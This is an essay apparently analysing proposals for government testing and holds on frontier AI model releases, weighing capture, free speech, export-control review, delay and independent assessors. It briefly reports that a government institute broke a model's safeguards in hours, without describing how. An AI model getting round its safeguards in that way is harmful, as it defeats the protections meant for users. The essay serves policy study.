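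Britain's AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, which shows that a government can build a capable team. Without the power to delay a release, such a team can still help a developer that is willing to listen, but it has less effect on an unwilling one.

Skilled people also move between the regulators and the companies. Three people who worked on the report by Singer and colleagues have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Californian office that receives incident reports, respectively. This is normal in a small field, and a government that hired nobody with industry ties would have few experts. But it means an official may be judging the work of a former colleague or a future employer.

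The more common worry about capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage, is that large firms will shape the rules to suit themselves. Suppose a government review costs any developer $5 million in staff time and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 25% for a startup with $20 million. Large developers can therefore support strict rules fairly cheaply, which is a reason to read Anthropic's draft bill with some suspicion. Sacks's criticism deserves the same suspicion, because venture capitalists invest in the startups that the bill would cover.

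Setting fees in proportion to revenue would reduce this advantage, and so would having the government pay for the tests. Neither would eliminate it, because a large company can still send more lawyers to a hearing than a small one can.

### Free speech and the courts

An American licensing law would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which makes it especially hard for officials to block speech before it is published. The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A panel of federal appeal judges agreed with him in 1999 that the rules were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew the decision so more judges could hear the case, and the government loosened the rules. Another appeal court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

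It is far from clear that model weights deserve the same protection. People write source code partly so that other people can read it, but nobody writes weights or can read them in that way. A law aimed at a model's ability to break into computers would also be easier to defend than one aimed at the opinions in its output. The argument for protection is strongest for someone who wants to publish weights and weakest for a company that sells access to a model on its own servers.

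If judges did treat a release as speech, they might impose conditions like those in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and to carry the burden of proof there. Under similar rules for AI, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, instead of the developer having to show that it was safe. If tests were inconclusive, the release could go ahead.

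Export controls offer companies less protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company could still argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the act, but couldn't rely on the usual complaint that officials had acted arbitrarily. Anyone who wants quick and fair review of these decisions should prefer a new statute to more letters like the one of 12 June.

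### Delay and foreign rivals

A 30-day government review would take over 40% of the ten weeks between versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. It need not delay the release by 30 days, because government testers can work at the same time as the developer's testers, as the outside testers did in the imaginary developer's calendar. BGR expects some disagreement about the 30 days but considers a voluntary scheme a workable start.

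How a government intervenes matters as much as how long it takes. A hold before release leaves customers with the model they already have, whereas the June withdrawal took away a model that businesses had begun to use, without a published timetable. A planned review that caught the same problem before launch would have disrupted those customers much less.

The harder objection is that a government can hold back only the models within its reach. If the US government delays an American model and a Chinese developer then publishes the weights of a similar one, American users get the model later and still face the danger. The EU's law covers any developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based, but the Commission can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

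Supporters can reply that even a short delay helps if defenders use it, as Mozilla did during Project Glasswing. A law could require officials to check that defenders are using the time and to lift the hold if a foreign model makes it pointless.

Governments could extend their reach through agreements with each other, but many proposed agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is very bad news for these plans, since a country could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to be noticed. Nesov answers that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require. If they require much more than today's models use, inspectors may still be able to find the clusters that could train such a model.

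Secrecy creates another international problem. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the August framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American developers could lose access to Britain's institute, one of the best outside testers. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's November release, so either the framework doesn't forbid all such sharing or officials made an exception.

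### Proposals for approval and independent assessors

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation, under which a company must run experiments that meet minimum standards before the government will license its product. They found that frontier AI fits this approach badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some harms, those harms can spread beyond the user, and many companies may help turn a model into a product. They concluded that governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their tests before relying on approval.

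Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrate the first difficulty, because a regulator would have to decide whether to license the weights they share, the two products, or each later change to the filters. It could reasonably license each product and exempt small changes, as long as somebody checked that the changes were small.

The Center for American Progress has a more limited proposal, which is for Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any use of the power would have to be disclosed, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The think tank regards two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Compared with requiring approval before release, this approach leaves most releases alone and is less burdensome when models turn out to be harmless. Its weakness is that officials need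 to know about a danger before they can act on it, so it would have to come with a duty to test and report.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concentrates on who does the testing. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

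These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Because AI developers don't fund them, they are more independent of the industry than most testers. They are less independent of the government, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which also includes the NSA. They could catch an honest mistake in the agency's tests, but only a court or Congress could correct a politically motivated decision.

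A statute could combine these ideas by having an outside assessor test the model and letting officials hold it for 30 days, after which the hold would lapse unless a judge extended it. This would give people who fear abuse a deadline and court review, but it would not satisfy those who want the developer to carry the burden of proof, because inconclusive tests would end in a release. Congress could shift some of that burden to the developer by letting a judge extend the hold if the developer had refused access or skipped a required test, but not merely because the science was immature.

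### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how well a government would use this power, which people can measure. Officials could start by publishing the criteria for a hold, each review's start and end dates, and the reasons for each decision, leaving out dangerous details. The objection about delay would be much weaker if reviews usually finished within the developer's own testing period, but it would be right if they regularly ran for months.

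The most useful figure would be the number of serious dangers that government testers found and the developer had missed. Developers would have to submit their own results before the government began testing, because otherwise each side could claim afterwards that it had already known about a danger. Outside experts with security clearances could judge whether the findings were serious.

Drawing a conclusion from this record would take time. If 20 reviews in a row found nothing new, the true rate of missed dangers could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Someone who thinks the reviews are worthwhile if they catch one missed danger in 50 releases wouldn't have to change their mind until about 149 reviews had found nothing. But a few serious finds would quickly make the case that developers' own tests aren't enough.

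Favouritism would be hard to measure with so few developers. Investigators could compare waiting times for companies on good and bad terms with the administration, but a decision might be slow because the model is more dangerous. A better check would be to give the assessors' findings to a second panel without naming the company, and see whether it reached the same decision as the officials.

The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June could be examined now, because the department knows why it acted and what had changed by 30 June. If the models had a serious fault that Anthropic had missed and then repaired, the episode would be the best evidence so far for giving the government the power to hold back a release. But if nothing about the models or their safeguards had changed, it would be some of the best evidence against leaving that power to officials alone.
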